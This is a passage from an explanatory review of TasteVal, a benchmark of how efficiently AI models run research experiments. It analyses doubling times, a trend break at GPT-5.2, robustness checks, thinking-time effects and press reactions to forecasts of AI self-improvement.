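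The same curve can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. Suppose final scores double every 14.6 months throughout. Going from 0.20 to 0.52 then takes 20 months, during which the compute multiplier rises fourfold, from 1/32 to 1/8, and so doubles every 10 months. Going from 0.70 to 1.10 takes 9.5 months, during which the multiplier rises eightfold and so doubles every 3.2 months. The multiplier doubles faster in the second period because the models have reached a flatter part of the curve, where the same gain in score corresponds to more hours.

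This could explain much of the change that Jaffe and Sherburn found. Their two measures had almost the same doubling time before December 2025 (14.0 and 14.6 months), as we would expect if the models were still on a steep part of the curve, but diverged afterward.

Another check in TasteVal's appendix fits this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short and recalculated the multipliers, the doubling time of the performance multiplier fell from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 11.6 at 10 hours and 10.5 at 5 hours. The recent doubling time of the compute multiplier got longer as the budget shrank, although it stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months at budgets of 10 hours or more. With less time, the curves have flattened less and the two growth rates are closer together.

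The compute multiplier is still a valid measure. If experiments are expensive, halving the hours needed is valuable even when the final score barely moves, which is why forecasts of AI research use this measure. The performance multiplier also has a weakness, because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the expert's result. But because of the flattening, a break in the compute multiplier needn't reflect a sudden change in how models learn.

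EdgeBench measures points gained in a fixed time, which is closer to TasteVal's performance multiplier than to its compute multiplier. The two three-month figures therefore describe different quantities and don't confirm each other.

### The break in December 2025

A single line fits the compute multiplier poorly. Models in the middle of the period fall below the line and those at both ends lie above it, as they would if growth was slow and then sped up. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The best fit came from a break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fitting a separate line to each side raised $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.96, and the improvement was statistically significant even after accounting for the search over dates (Chow statistic 26.5, $p<0.001$).

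The date of the break is less certain. When it was re-estimated in each resample, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and on GPT-5.4, about three months later, in another 20%. A gradual acceleration, like the one a flattening curve produces, would also leave the best date uncertain.

Some of the change looks like a jump, though. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a compute multiplier of 0.12, and GPT-5.2 followed within weeks at 0.28. The performance multiplier also jumped, from 0.37 to 0.70, which the curve's flattening can't explain. The break test on the performance multiplier also peaked at GPT-5.2, but it wasn't significant ($p=0.12$). With only 17 models in the fit, the test could easily miss a moderate change, so the null result is only weak evidence that final performance didn't accelerate.

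Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date. If only general progress had sped up, each doubling of the multiplier should still take the same number of index points. A doubling took 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and 4.6 afterwards. Skill at experiments may therefore have outpaced general ability, although a flattening score curve would have the same effect.

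The fit includes 17 models, six from before the break and 11 from GPT-5.2 onward. Those 11 span less than ten months, which is a lot of models for that period compared with the other trends here. The fit also includes leading models that did not set a record, such as GPT-5.4, whose compute multiplier of 0.21 was below its predecessor's. Including them limits the upward bias that comes from counting only record-setters.

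Five of the 11 models are from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, so they are not 11 independent observations, but the trend is similar within each company. OpenAI's models rose from 0.28 (GPT-5.2) to 1.60 (GPT-6 Astra), and Anthropic's from 0.40 (Claude Opus 4.6, released in February) to 2.30 (Opus 5.5). These increases happened by the time TasteVal appeared on 5 October, so the doubling time is at most 3.9 months for OpenAI and 3.2 for Anthropic. These are rough figures based on two models each, but they suggest that the fast growth doesn't depend on a single developer.

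The estimate also held up when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method. The median doubling time since the break was 2.7 months in their standard resamples and stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 in every variation:

- Comparing every model directly with the experts, without the chain of references, kept it within this range.
- Dropping the two newest models lengthened it to 3.0 months. A break still showed up in 82% of resamples, compared with at least 91% in all the other variations.
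- Forcing the two lines to meet shortened it to 2.5 months, probably because the second line then had to absorb the jump at GPT-5.2 in its slope.

All these variations use the same eight tasks. The 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months is a better measure of the uncertainty because it also accounts for chance in which tasks were included. That interval corresponds to a fivefold to 130-fold increase over a year.

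### Hidden scores, a single agent and more thinking

Real research problems seldom come with a quick, reliable score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the validation data, and told the researcher only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often built them from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

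Opus 5 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scores visible and about 9.5 times as efficient without them. These results don't suggest that progress depends on having a clean score, but two models and four tasks are too few to rule it out, and neither model's drop in efficiency without the scores was statistically significant. Comparing the models' results without scores to the experts' baseline also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

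Splitting the work between a researcher and a programmer might hold a model back, since the researcher never sees the code. But the split did not measurably hurt Opus 4.8, whose multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 in the usual set-up. The single agent launched about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. This result is weak evidence about the trend, however, because an older model that programs badly would probably do much worse doing both jobs, which would make growth look faster.

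Thinking time made a larger difference. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest effort setting and 1.29 at its highest. A modified harness made it produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. This raised its efficiency by a further 38%, with an interval from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. With this harness, Opus 5 often wrote down a numerical prediction before each result and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment.

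This matters for the trend because the models didn't all run at comparable settings. Opus 4.5 had a thinking budget of 24,000 tokens, and the OpenAI reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 ran at "high". Every later model in the fit ran at "xhigh" or "max". Opus 5's multiplier more than doubled between its lowest and highest settings, an increase equal to over three months of growth at the recent rate. Part of the growth since December 2025 may therefore come from newer models thinking longer between experiments. They would still be getting more out of each hour of experiments, but that differs from learning more from the same amount of thought.

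### Reasons to doubt the rate

Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish problems that affect the multiplier's level from those that affect its growth. An error in the experts' baseline mostly affects the level, since it shifts every model by about the same factor. The experts had 5.6 experiments rejected per run, usually for vague descriptions, and the rejections became much rarer toward the end, so they may have needed time to get used to the system. They also cost an average of $9,123 per run, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Neither the rejections nor the cost changes the doubling time much.

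They give two reasons why the rate might be too high for AI research in general. TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, which may be improving more slowly. Progress so far has also come from models getting better at tuning and recombining known methods, so it may slow down once those gains run out and models need new ideas.

They also think the rate could be too low. TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, while leading laboratories run many in parallel, and efficiency may be growing faster in that setting. Developers may not have trained models specifically for this skill yet, and growth could speed up if they do. But a model trained on similar problems would also begin with more knowledge, which TasteVal would count as efficiency.

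The faster rate has attracted most of the attention. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) cites the three-month doubling and recent advances in mathematics as reasons to expect that AI systems could build their own successors in 2027. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the highest-scoring model. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) objects that the figure measures efficiency on these tasks, not general intelligence, and points out that final performance shows no such acceleration. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* also notes that the models never had to choose a problem. In *AI #189*, Zvi concludes in one line that AIs are good at the kind of research taste we can measure.

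TasteVal doesn't test how well models judge which research is worth doing, and results on that skill are less impressive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. People's preferences between proposals are a less solid standard than a test score, and safety research is only one field. But the result suggests that models remain well behind experts at judging which research is worth doing, even though Fable 5's successor is close to them at running experiments on TasteVal.
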